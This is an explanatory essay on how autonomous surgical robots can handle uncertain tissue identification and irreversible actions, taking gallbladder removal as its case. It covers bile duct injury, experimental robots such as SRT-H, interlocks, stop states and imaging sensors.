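# How autonomous medical systems should act when sensing is uncertain and outcomes are irreversible

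## What these systems do today and why tissue identification matters

Autonomous medical systems choose an action on a patient and carry it out without a person directing each movement. An implanted defibrillator, for example, reads the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when its program calls for one. Most surgical robots are not autonomous, because a surgeon moves their instruments from a console, but research groups have built several that grasp, clip or cut tissue under software control. Such machines are difficult to design because their sensor data is often not enough to identify the tissue in front of the instrument, and because some of their actions are irreversible, meaning that the harm from a wrong action cannot be fully repaired.

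Gallbladder removal, one of the most common abdominal operations, involves both uncertain sensing and an irreversible outcome. A robot doing this operation would have to clip and cut the cystic duct. Just before the cut, its camera would show an exposed tube that runs towards the gallbladder and that its software has labelled the cystic duct. If the label is right, the patient will probably go home the same day. But the common bile duct can look like the cystic duct on camera, and if the software has confused them, the robot would sever the main channel from the liver to the bowel.

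### How gallbladder removal goes

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile, a digestive fluid. Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct. The cystic duct is a short side branch that connects the gallbladder to this main duct. Below the junction, the main duct is called the common bile duct and continues to the small bowel. A person can do without the gallbladder and cystic duct but needs the main duct.

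In the laparoscopic (keyhole) version, the surgeon works with long instruments through small incisions and watches video from a camera inside the abdomen. One instrument pulls the gallbladder to stretch the tissue around it. The surgeon uses another to strip fat and connective tissue out of the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver, until the cystic duct and the cystic artery are free of surrounding tissue. The surgeon then clips and cuts both, peels the gallbladder off the liver and removes it through one of the incisions.

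Surgeons are supposed to obtain the critical view of safety before cutting, to avoid cutting the wrong structure. Steven Strasberg and colleagues described this view in 1995, and *CasCVS-Net* (Toh, Ren and colleagues, 2026) summarises its three conditions: only the cystic duct and the cystic artery enter the gallbladder, the hepatocystic triangle is clear of other tissue, and the lower part of the gallbladder has been separated from the cystic plate, the surface it lies on against the liver. Together, these conditions identify the duct and artery by elimination. Once the triangle is clear and the lower gallbladder is free, two tubes entering the gallbladder can hardly be anything else.

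Professional societies recommend the view in a joint guideline, but surgeons seldom achieve it. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) cites video audits that found it correctly achieved in only 9% to 16% of operations. Most of the remaining patients come to no harm, because the duct is usually what it appears to be. This is a problem for training robots on recordings of ordinary surgery, because in most of them the surgeon will have cut without meeting the safety conditions and without harming the patient.

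Bile duct injury, meaning damage to the main duct, occurs in roughly 0.3% to 0.7% of laparoscopic gallbladder removals, according to Toh and colleagues and *When Critical View of Safety Fails*. The latter puts this at three times the rate in open surgery. Doctors can manage many small leaks with an endoscope or by waiting. A severed main duct needs reconstruction, most commonly by joining a loop of small bowel to the duct that remains near the liver, and *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* reports that many patients live with lifelong illness and repeated procedures. In its May 2025 *Bulletin*, the American College of Surgeons reported mortality after such injuries as high as 20.8%, which is 8.8% above the expected rate for patients of those ages. Most of those patients would have died anyway, but the excess is serious for what is normally an outpatient operation.

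### Why surgeons cut the wrong duct

The classic study of what causes these injuries is *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003). The team studied 252 patients who had come to them after a major injury elsewhere, using operative notes, X-rays and, for 22 operations, unedited video. They judged the primary cause to be a visual illusion in 97% of cases and found faulty technique in 3%.

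In the most common pattern, 61% of the series, the surgeon mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct and deliberately cut it. The videos show that adhesions held the neck of the gallbladder against the common duct and hid the real cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the common duct rose into view and seemed to run straight into the gallbladder's base. Clearing the tissue around the common duct reinforced the mistake, because the freed duct then moved with the gallbladder, as a cystic duct should. The dissection was tidy and there was little bleeding. In 188 of the 252 operations (75%), the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury, and someone noticed early enough to limit the damage in only 15.

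Routine extra imaging often did not alert surgeons to the injury. A cholangiogram is an X-ray taken after injecting dye into the bile ducts, and it can show which duct the surgeon is holding. Surgeons in the series took 60 routine cholangiograms. Forty-three showed the injury, but surgeons read only nine of those correctly. When surgeons took a cholangiogram because they already suspected a problem, 17 of 18 led them to the injury. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because a suspicious surgeon has usually seen some other sign of trouble. Way and colleagues attributed the misreadings to confirmation bias, arguing that once surgeons had decided which duct was which, they explained away whatever did not fit, often by calling an unexpected tube an "accessory" duct.

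The 97% figure needs some care because Way and colleagues assigned the causes in hindsight and had no comparison group of operations that went well. They also defined misperception broadly, including both surgeons who saw a duct but misidentified it and surgeons who damaged a duct hidden under inflamed tissue while believing it was a safe distance away. Based on their breakdown by type of injury, a little under three quarters of the cases were of the first kind and about a quarter were of the second. For a machine, these are separate failures, because software that correctly labels every structure on the screen would prevent the first kind of injury but not injuries to ducts that never appear on the screen.

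Like those surgeons, a robot guided by the same camera image can't feel a structure through the tissue that covers it. Way and colleagues considered this the biggest loss in keyhole surgery. Software doesn't have to hold on to its first label as people do, but a program that records "cystic duct found" and moves on to clipping with no later check will repeat the surgeons' mistake whenever that label is wrong.

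### Levels of autonomy

How much tissue identification matters depends on how much of the procedure the machine controls. In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | Who decides and who acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A remote-controlled robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
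| 1, robot assistance | The person has continuous control and the robot gives some mechanical guidance | A virtual boundary that resists the instrument |
| 2, task autonomy | The person starts a specific task and the robot performs it | The surgeon marks where a running suture should go and the robot sews it |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies and the person selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's intention and adjusts |
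| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" with a senior surgeon watching |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed | None: Yang and colleagues called it science fiction |

On this scale, a robot that identified the cystic duct on its own and cut it while a surgeon watched would be at level 4. If the surgeon had to approve the plan before the cut, the robot would be closer to level 3.

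Authors apply the scale differently, so the same level can mean different things in different papers. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, start the scale at 1 and give that rating to the da Vinci, a widely used robot that a surgeon steers from a console. It would be at level 0 under Yang and colleagues' definitions. Lee and colleagues put a robot that mills bone to an approved plan at level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, rate the same kind of machine at level 4 and say that implanted defibrillators effectively work at level 5. The levels also describe only how work is divided between human and machine. They don't indicate how bad a mistake would be, and Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure.

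### What hospitals use in late 2026

Lee and colleagues searched the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases for surgical robots cleared from 2015 to December 2023 and found 49. Forty-two of them (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. None reached level 4 or 5. Only 19 of the 49 were submitted with clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

The seven robots above level 1 are a mixed group:

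- At level 2, Senhance moves the surgical camera automatically, CorPath GRX makes preset movements to help steer instruments through blood vessels, AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a treatment map, and TMINI is a handheld knee-surgery tool that compensates for the surgeon's hand movements.
- At level 3, TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip implants, iSR'obot Mona Lisa plans a prostate biopsy and positions the needle guide, and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplant.

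ARTAS comes closest to choosing its own targets, because it tracks individual follicles and adjusts when the patient moves, but a wrong choice means only that the patient loses a hair. None of the seven systems, as Lee and colleagues describe them, identifies internal structures by itself and then cuts one.

That count stops at the end of 2023, but later accounts are similar. Robots in clinical use still keep a person in the control loop and automate little beyond limited tasks, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review from May. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the newest model, the da Vinci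 5, received European clearance for force-feedback instruments in September 2026. These instruments let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling through the controls, which restores a little of the lost sense of touch. The surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments.

For years, hospitals have used machines that alter tissue without a person holding the tool. Gumbs and colleagues list bone-milling robots, lasers that reshape the cornea, and radiosurgery systems that deliver a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. They describe this autonomy as "programmed rather than learned". For bone milling, software builds a plan from the patient's anatomy and the surgeon approves it. The surgeon then registers the anatomy, matching the plan to the bone's actual position on the table. The robot removes the bone while the surgeon watches the cutter and the monitor.

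Tissue identification is a much smaller problem for a bone-cutting robot, because a person has already identified the tissue on a scan before the operation, without time pressure. Bone keeps its shape, so the scan remains accurate during cutting, provided the registration is right. A gallbladder moves when the surgeon pulls on it and changes shape during dissection, and the structure that matters may only come into view halfway through. A robot operating on it has to interpret the tissue as it goes and choose each movement accordingly.

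Fixed-plan machines usually cut bone and adaptive machines usually cut soft tissue, but there are exceptions. AquaBeam cuts soft tissue by following a map drawn beforehand, while *ArthroCut* (2026) presents a learned policy for knee replacement that adjusts its bone cuts during the operation. The important difference for safety is whether a person identifies the tissue before the machine moves or the machine identifies it during the operation.

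### What exists only in experiments

Adaptive robots for soft tissue remain in the laboratory. Some experiments are ex vivo, on tissue removed from a body or on a cadaver, and others are in vivo, in a living animal. Many use artificial models or computer simulation instead. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. About 70% dealt with guiding the camera. For testing, 62% used artificial models, 19% computer simulation and 19% ex vivo tissue. The review included only studies that measured effects on the surgeon's experience or performance, so it leaves out much of the work in the field, including most of what follows.

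The experiments differ greatly in how much harm a mistake could do. Robots that only control a camera are at the low end. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot arm held the camera in live pigs and kept it pointed at the instruments while surgeons operated by hand. *EndoRSI* (2026) tested a learned method for steering an endoscope through six pig windpipes ex vivo.

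The robot in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) grasped and stretched the bowel of live pigs while working beside a surgeon. In an earlier experiment described by Yee and colleagues, Long and colleagues trained control policies in simulation and then used them in a live animal to pull tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips.

Suturing is the longest-running line of research in autonomous surgery. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) has sutured soft tissue in vivo under supervision and has joined the ends of cut bowel in pigs by keyhole surgery. It used engineered planning software and markers that showed it where the tissue was. The markers removed much of the problem of identifying tissue.

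Autonomous cutting experiments have mostly used easy targets. According to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), the first robot to autonomously remove a simulated tumour from soft material took rubber lumps out of silicone pads in 2016. Later groups made mostly surface cuts in pig tongues, pig livers and artificial kidneys. Only three studies had removed a complete mass, and none addressed how to image a deep cut while the tissue deforms and blocks the view.

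In recent experiments, a Johns Hopkins robot called SRT-H completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight ex vivo gallbladders, and the robot built by Yee and colleagues finished three of four appendix removals in live rabbits, with a surgeon selecting each phase. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, but a person operated it remotely throughout, which is level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale.

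*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that, as of January 2026, there had been no clinical investigation of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. This is consistent with the bone mills and eye lasers only if "autonomous surgical AI" means software that interprets tissue and chooses its own actions. Nordqvist, writing in September and citing a May review in *Nature Reviews Urology*, likewise says the advanced soft-tissue demonstrations were done on ex vivo tissue and animals. Nobody yet has patient data on how often such a robot would mistake one duct for another.

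## Finding the steps that cannot be undone and placing stops before them

Even without that error rate, a designer can work out where a mistaken label would do lasting harm. Most of a robot's actions during a gallbladder removal do the patient little harm if they are wrong. To find the exceptions, the designer lists every action in the procedure and notes whether anyone could reverse it, how much the reversal would harm the patient, and how long it would remain possible.

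### Grading each action

The list of steps has to be fine-grained. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, divide the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal into 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a resting position. Even "cut" is too coarse for placing a stop. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which defines success on the same kind of research robot, breaks the cutting of the cystic duct into pulling on the gallbladder, moving the scissors between two clips, drawing the duct a few millimetres away and closing the blades. The robot can repeat the first three as often as needed. The last useful place to stop is when the blades are around the duct but still open.

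A first grading for gallbladder removal might look like this:

| Action | If it was a mistake | Time available to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the camera | The robot moves it back | Unlimited, unless an instrument is working out of view |
| Retract (pull tissue aside) | Letting go is enough, unless the pull has torn something | Short under a hard pull, longer under a gentle one |
| Dissect | Separated tissue does not rejoin, but the patient can spare most of it | None, though the robot can stop before it reaches a duct or vessel |
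| Apply energy (heat tissue with electric current) | A slight burn may heal; a deep one on a duct may leak or scar | None, and the damage may show only days later |
| Clip | A surgeon can take the clip off, but it may have crushed the duct wall | Minutes at little cost; after the operation, another procedure |
| Cut | Repair or reconstruction | None |

More error is tolerable when an action can be undone, such as moving a surgical camera. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) tested a learned policy, meaning a neural network that turns camera images into movements, on an artificial model of the body. When told to level the horizon, the policy succeeded in five of ten attempts, taking 36 seconds on average when it succeeded, compared with just under 10 for a person. These results would be unacceptable for a robot cutting with scissors, but when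 a camera movement fails, the surgeon can try again or move the camera by hand.

Teams that collect training data already sort actions this way, for practical reasons. Hansen and colleagues wanted many repetitions of every task on each of their 34 pig gallbladders, so they disabled the latches on the clips and placed the scissors around the tube without fully closing them. They used a working clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition. Yee and colleagues, whose robot removed the appendixes of live rabbits, had their surgeon rehearse the cut using the foot pedal without current, and finally divide the appendix once per animal. If a team has to fake an action to repeat it, the action belongs at the bottom of the table.

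Faking the irreversible steps in demonstrations leaves the least data about the most dangerous moments. Hansen and colleagues filled in the missing scissor closures by smoothly extending the recorded jaw position to fully closed. The rabbit policy learned from 849 live demonstrations on four animals, so at most four of those demonstrations show electric current cutting tissue.

Clips are reversible only briefly. Suppose the robot puts one across the common bile duct. A surgeon who notices within a minute or two can remove it, and the duct may recover. If nobody notices, bile backs up behind the clip and the patient returns days later with jaundice. A check right after clipping is therefore much more useful than the same check at the end of the operation, and it should come before the robot fetches the scissors.

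Dissection is harder to grade because no single stroke matters much. But many strokes along the common bile duct can strip away the small vessels that feed its wall, and the duct may narrow months later. Dissection also changes what the camera sees. In Way and colleagues' series, it made the common duct look more like the cystic duct, which helped lead surgeons to cut the wrong one. Grading each stroke separately misses these cumulative effects, so the system also needs running totals, such as how long it has applied current near the duct or how much of the duct it has exposed, and a limit at which it has to stop and reassess.

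### SRT-H and the case for recovery

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the fullest demonstration of clipping and cutting so far in *SRT-H*. Their robot uses one network to plan and another to move. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, every three seconds the planner takes in the five most recent camera frames and produces an instruction in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also produces a yes-or-no flag for whether something has gone wrong and, if so, a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The flag determines whether the instruction or the correction goes to the motion network, which uses it, along with images from the main camera and two cameras on the instruments, to generate about two seconds of movement.

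Both networks learned by copying people. The training set held about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 ex vivo pig gallbladders. Some demonstrations show a task going well, and in others the operator deliberately began with an error, such as a missed grasp or a misaligned clip applier, and then corrected it. Axel Krieger, who leads the Johns Hopkins group, told Science Friday in *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team had to guess how the robot might fail and add those failures to the data by hand.

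The team then ran the robot on eight previously unseen gallbladders. It completed all 17 tasks on each without human correction, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools. Eight cases are little evidence of how rare failures are. According to ZME Science, the robot corrected its own mistakes about six times per procedure. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the planner's accuracy as 97% for the next step, 95% for the flag and 70% for choosing the right correction among 18 kinds. The planner runs again three seconds later, so a wrong correction need not make the procedure fail.

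The project page for *SRT-H* defends this approach openly. The chance of failure grows with the number of steps, no learned system is perfect, and so the authors would rather build one that can recover from "small, non-critical mistakes" than try to eliminate every error. A little arithmetic supports them. Let task *i* go wrong with probability *pᵢ*, and let the robot recover from a share *rᵢ* of those errors. If the errors are independent, then

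P(whole phase succeeds) = ∏ (1 − *pᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)).

With a hypothetical error rate of 3% per task and no recovery, the robot completes all 17 tasks only 60% of the time. If it recovers from nine errors in ten, the figure rises to 95%. But *r* is zero for a completed cut, so with two cutting tasks the figure falls to 90%, and those two tasks cause more failures than the other fifteen combined. Perfect recovery on the other fifteen would raise it only to 94%, so any further improvement would have to come from making fewer wrong cuts.

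In one of the published videos, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the planner redirected it to a single tube. This recovery worked because the clip had not yet latched. The planner can't reliably correct a cut in the same way, because scissors that start to close just after one planning cycle can finish before the next.

The correction also adjusted only the instrument's position and assumed the target was right. Krieger describes the robot's self-correction as adapting to small displacements, such as a clip applier that doesn't quite catch the artery. The training data gave the networks little chance to learn about a different error, choosing the wrong duct. People had dissected each gallbladder to the critical view of safety before recording began, and they discarded about 10% of the specimens for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. For the remaining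 specimens, the instructions refer to a "left tube", which Hansen and colleagues say is typically the cystic duct. If a patient's left tube is a different structure, a robot trained this way can still place a clip on it very accurately.

The tool change before cutting is an obvious place for a stop. After the third clip on each tube, SRT-H already returns to its resting position and waits while a person swaps the clip applier for scissors. Someone could use this pause to establish which tube the robot is about to cut before attaching the scissors.

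### What a robot can still do after a cut

Recovery from some errors restores the earlier situation. *SurgeCount* (2026), a system for counting surgical sponges with a two-armed robot, recovers by letting go of the sponge and returning to the start, using movements it has already learned. This leaves the sponge undamaged, but a robot using scissors has no movement that can undo a cut.

After a cut, a robot can correct its plan for the next one. *ProCut* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cuts thin sheets of tissue with electric current, one short segment at a time. It models the sheet as a mesh of springs and a cut as a curve along which the springs lose their stiffness. After each segment, the software adjusts that curve until the simulated sheet matches the surface reconstructed from camera images, and it tracks several candidate curves in case the images are noisy.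 The next segment then begins where the last one actually ended instead of where it was planned to end, which keeps a small error from spreading along the whole cut. However, if the first segment went into a duct, the correction gives the system an accurate estimate of the damage but does not repair it.

In gallbladder removal, the most useful step after the first cut is to look for signs that it was wrong, such as bile in the field or an unexpected second opening. The SRT-H sequence has seven tasks between cutting the first tube and cutting the second, so there is time to stop before another irreversible action. The surgeon could then take a cholangiogram and call in a specialist while the patient is still under anaesthesia. This is valuable because surgeons often miss these injuries during the operation. But it only limits the harm, so a designer shouldn't count it as recovery when claiming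 that the system handles its own errors.

### Five gates before the current

By contrast, the rabbit experiment, published in September 2026, required certain conditions to be met before its most dangerous action. Yee and colleagues believe it was the first time a learned policy had activated electrosurgery in a living animal. Two robot arms held a grasper and a cutting instrument through ports in the animal's abdomen. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, pressed a key to tell the policy which phase of the operation it was in, and could take back control at any moment.

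Current could flow only if a request passed five gates, which together formed an interlock:

1. The policy's output for electrosurgery exceeded an activation threshold.
2. It made two such requests in a row.
3. The jaw of the cutting instrument was closed.
4. The system was in its armed state.
5. An operator interlock permitted firing.

None of these five gates checks what tissue is in the jaw. The first two check the policy's own output. Requiring two requests filters out a momentary glitch, but the policy ran five times a second, so the two could come from nearly identical images a fifth of a second apart, and a policy that is consistently wrong will pass. The third and fourth check the state of the machine, but the jaw can close just as well on the wrong structure. Only the operator can recognize the wrong tissue, and only if the surgeon is watching and can identify it. None of the five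 caps total firing time, so they don't prevent damage from building up.

The gates worked as designed, and the jaw was closed in all 108 samples recorded during firing. The policy completed the appendix removal in three of four rabbits, each in a single run of 15 to 34 seconds, with 3.0 to 4.6 seconds of current. All four animals survived the week of observation.

Before testing on an animal, the team also limited the policy's false-fire rate to 0.05 and its missed-fire rate to 0.30 on recordings it had not trained on. The policy scored 0.019 and 0.032, respectively. Setting the false-fire limit six times lower is sensible, because a missed firing causes only a brief delay before the policy can request it again, while a false one causes a burn.

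The surgeon's keypress probably did more for safety than any of the automatic gates. In the original design, a second network estimated the phase from video (approach for the grasp, lift, approach for the cut, cut). Because the phases come in a fixed order, the team let the estimate move only forward, which made any mistaken advance permanent. On a rabbit cadaver, the estimate reached the cutting phase within a median of 10.6 seconds. In the live animals, it agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6% of control steps. The team gave the decision to the surgeon, so a person determined when the cutting phase began.

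The surgeon also compared the starting position of the arms with the range seen in the demonstrations. In two of the three successful cases, only four of the six measures fell inside that range, and the run went ahead. Perhaps the range was narrower than necessary. But a check doesn't work as a stop if people usually proceed when it fails, so the team should either widen the range or enforce it.

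In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the left arm with its joints close to their limits. A separate controller detected this and aborted before any command from the policy reached the tissue, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. This was about the best moment to fail, since nothing had started. An abort two seconds after the current was switched on would have left a half-divided appendix clamped in the jaw. Before an irreversible action begins, the controller should therefore check that the arm can complete the entire movement, including the withdrawal.

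### Forbidden zones, limits and monitors

Some protections, such as forbidden zones, apply at all times rather than at a single step. The software keeps the instrument out of these regions, whatever the policy commands. In a commentary published alongside *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins recommends patient-specific models that keep a robot's actions within such protective boundaries.

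*Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a zone's boundaries require an accurate match between the robot's coordinates and the patient's anatomy, and that current robots typically carry out their plans without any independent check of that match. An error in the match displaces the zone by the same amount. Automating the check has proved difficult. One method from 2015 failed in more than 6% of cases even in the application it was designed for. People who were shown the alignment judged errors better than chance, but not well enough to rely on.

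In gallbladder removal, the natural forbidden zone is the common bile duct, but the robot can draw the zone only after deciding which tube that is. If the software mislabels the cystic duct as the common bile duct and vice versa, it will fence off the cystic duct and leave the common bile duct open to the scissors. The zone doesn't protect against misidentification because it depends on the same label as the cut. A rule that keeps the instrument close against the gallbladder wall could still work when the duct labels are wrong, because software is less likely to misidentify the whole gallbladder than a single duct.

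When a structure is labelled correctly but its position is uncertain, the system can enlarge the zone around it to cover the places it might be. Cho and colleagues describe a 2021 method for brain surgery by Frisken and colleagues that combines uncertainty about a structure's edge and the predicted shift of the brain during the operation into a single risk volume for the planner to avoid. A similar method would suit a duct hidden under inflamed tissue, provided the software has identified that a duct is there.

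Force limits guard mostly against tearing. The rabbit robot limited force indirectly, by tracking how far the shaft of its keyhole instrument strayed from its pivot at the port where it enters the body. In the team's simulator, the shaft strayed when the policy pushed hard on tissue. The real system was set to abort at 5 mm, and under policy control the shaft never strayed more than 0.84 mm. Every sample above 5 mm that day came while a person was steering. A force limit does little to prevent cutting the wrong duct, however, because sharp scissors need hardly any force.

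Speed limits buy time to react. Krieger said his team ran SRT-H quite slowly so that people could step in. Yee and colleagues capped their arms at 50 mm per second, although the surgeon's hands had reached 110 in the demonstrations. That cap is still fast next to a bile duct. The team measured the arm's response as a delay of 85 milliseconds plus a lag with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. An arm that responds this way trails a steadily moving command by

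speed × (delay + time constant) = 50 × (0.085 + 0.205) = 14.5 mm.

The tip would travel about that far after the commands stopped changing, unless the controller braked it separately. The common bile duct is normally less than a centimetre wide. At 10 mm per second the overrun drops to about 3 mm, so the speed limit should fall as the instrument nears anything it could damage permanently.

Monitors interrupt a robot during movement when they detect signs of a problem. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) describes one that slightly disturbs the process a policy uses to generate its next movements, then measures how far apart the resulting paths spread. When the paths diverge, the robot carries out only the first part of the plan and then plans again. This raised the rate of complete success from 55% to 80% on tissue-handling tasks,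 but only from 55% to 60% on needle tasks.

This kind of monitor detects only policies whose paths change under small disturbances. A policy heading confidently for the wrong duct would produce the same path each time, so the monitor would not stop it. The SRT-H planner has a related weakness as a check on the motion policy, because both learned from the same recordings of the same selected anatomy and both use the main camera. The joint-limit controller in the rabbit experiment was independent, because detecting that an arm is near its limits does not depend on how the policy interprets the image. An independent monitor for tissue identity would need another source of information, such as a cholangiogram or a person who has not yet seen the robot's label.

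Stopping to replan more often is not always safer. When Yee and colleagues had the policy replan after every movement instead of every three in simulation, the share of runs in which the instrument strained too far from its port rose from 19% to 69%. A low violation count can also be misleading, because a robot that does nothing stays within every limit. One version of the policy broke the same limit in only 6% of runs but never closed the instrument's jaw on tissue. The team therefore chose its design by how often the robot completed the approach without a violation.

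### Choosing where the machine goes when it stops

The designer has to decide where the instruments should be left after each stop. The easy default is to freeze them in place. That was harmless in the fourth rabbit, where the policy had not touched anything, and it is usually right for an instrument in open space.

Freezing can also last longer than intended. In *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026), a veterinarian used a remotely operated robot to dissect the gallbladder of a live pig. The feedback from the arms stalled for 3.7 of the 32.5 minutes of robotic work, and the team had to restart the software. A surgeon can tolerate such a stall if the instruments hold nothing, but not in several situations that come up in an ordinary gallbladder removal.

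If a grasper is holding a bleeding artery shut, the robot should freeze the jaw and must keep its grip even if it loses power, because a jaw that opens on a fault would restart the bleeding. If the artery is bleeding freely, freezing every instrument is dangerous because blood soon covers the camera's view, which anyone would need to decide what to do next. Suction should keep running, and the arms should move clear or go limp enough for a surgeon to push them aside.

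Tension causes harm more slowly, as a frozen grasper keeps pulling while the patient's breathing moves the tissue against it. Hansen and colleagues' data collectors let the gallbladder neck relax after each clip to prevent this damage. A robot that stops during retraction should also release the tension, unless its pull is preventing something worse. A robot that stops during electrosurgery should switch off the current at once and lift the instrument away from the duct, because the tip stays hot for a while.

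Half-closed scissors are the hardest case, and the right response depends on why the robot stopped. If a motor is overheating and nobody doubts which duct is in the blades, finishing the cut between the clips may be better for the patient than leaving a ragged partial cut. If the robot stopped because of doubt about which duct it is cutting, it should open the blades immediately, because a partly cut main duct is easier to repair than a severed one. A single emergency stop response can't cover both situations, so the designer has to record a safe state next to each action in the list, and sometimes two, one for a mechanical fault and one for doubt about the tissue.

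The camera policy described earlier stopped when instructed in all ten trials, which is good enough for a camera. For scissors or electric current, the stop command should bypass the learned policy and act directly on the motors and power supply, so that it works even when the policy has failed.

Someone also has to be able to take over before the delay harms the patient. In the rabbit experiment, the surgeon was already at the console and had operated on that part of the animal before. Taking a few minutes to restart the software would do no harm while the gallbladder lies slack, but if an artery is open, the surgeon needs working instruments in the abdomen within seconds.

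## Measuring how sure the system is about the tissue

Pausing before the robot cuts a duct helps only if the system can detect that it has the wrong one. This requires a sensor that can distinguish the cystic duct from the common bile duct, and software that estimates how likely the system is to have mislabeled the duct. Both are difficult because the two ducts have similar walls, carry the same bile, and differ mainly in where they lead.

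### What each sensor can tell apart

| Sensor | What it measures | Duct or other tissue? | Cystic or common bile duct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour video | Reflected visible light | Usually, once dissection exposes the duct | Only from the surrounding anatomy |
| Fluorescence with indocyanine green | Glow from a dye in the bile | Yes, near the surface | Only if the junction is visible |
| Hyperspectral imaging | Reflected light in many narrow colour bands | Probably, on exposed tissue | Unlikely |
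| Force sensing | Resistance to pushing and pulling | Sometimes, from stiffness or a pulse | No |
| Smoke analysis | Molecules that electrosurgery releases | Perhaps, but only after a burn | Unlikely |

Averages over all tissue types hide how poorly a network identifies some structures in colour video. Toh and colleagues trained their network on Endoscapes, a public set of 201 gallbladder operations, to outline the anatomy in each image. They scored each outline by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The average was 46.8% over all classes but 15.3% for the hepatocystic triangle and the cystic plate, which are the subject of two of the three safety conditions. The network was also so unsure of these structures that the team kept detections with a confidence as low as 0.1 to avoid losing them.

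Indocyanine green is a dye that the liver excretes into bile. Surgeons inject it into a vein or the gallbladder, and the bile ducts glow under near-infrared light. *Optimizing Indocyanine Green Fluorescence Cholangiography in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Tsavdaris, Geropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 randomised trials with 2,832 patients. In a 2019 trial, surgeons could see the common bile duct after dissection in 75.7% of patients with fluorescence and 50.0% under white light. For the junction between the cystic duct and the common bile duct, the figures were 68.8% and 44.7%. Seeing the junction matters most because both ducts contain bile and glow, so a robot that took any bright tube for the cystic duct could still cut the wrong one.

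Another trial in the review reported much higher figures. With the dye injected into a vein, surgeons saw the cystic duct in 97.5% of patients and the common bile duct in 96.3%. That 2026 trial, *Comparative Evaluation of Standard Cholangiography, Intravenous, and Intracholecystic Indocyanine Green Fluorescence Cholangiography*, included only elective operations, all performed by experienced consultants.

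Inflammation makes the dye less useful. The dye's light passes through only 5 to 10 mm of tissue, according to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, so a duct buried in thick tissue may not show. In a 2025 pilot study, *Fluorescence Cholangiography for Extrahepatic Bile Duct Visualization*, the dye helped surgeons see the cystic duct in 83% of patients with mild acute inflammation of the gallbladder but only 49% of those with moderate inflammation. By contrast, *Indocyanine green fluorescence-guided surgery in acute settings* cites series in which surgeons detected the duct in 80% to 100% of patients before dividing it. Part of the gap may be due to differences in what each team measured, since surgeons can see some ducts without the dye's help.

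Tsavdaris and colleagues found no proof that the dye prevents bile duct injuries, because the trials were too small to show it. At the usual rate of 0.3% to 0.7%, one would expect only about 8 to 20 injuries among all 2,832 patients. The trials also recorded what surgeons could see, and software might do better or worse with the same images.

A hyperspectral camera records a full spectrum of reflected light at each point of the image. *Use of Hyperspectral/Multispectral Imaging in Gastroenterology*, a 2019 review, describes experiments in pigs in which arteries, veins and the bile duct each had a distinct spectrum. *AI-Driven Hyperspectral Imaging in Clinical Medicine* (2026) cites one group that distinguished 20 organ types in living animals with over 95% accuracy, and another that recognised 13 types of abdominal tissue in people. In *Hyperspectral Fingerprints of Abdominal and Pelvic Organs*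 (2026), van de Weerd, van de Berg and colleagues measured the spectra of normal organs in patients, including the uterus, ovaries and intestines.

Telling an ovary from an intestine is easier than telling two bile ducts apart, because the ducts are made of much the same tissue and so probably have similar spectra. A hyperspectral camera could still prevent an artery from being mistaken for a duct. Wet tissue also produces glare, which *Medical hyperspectral imaging* reports can degrade classification.

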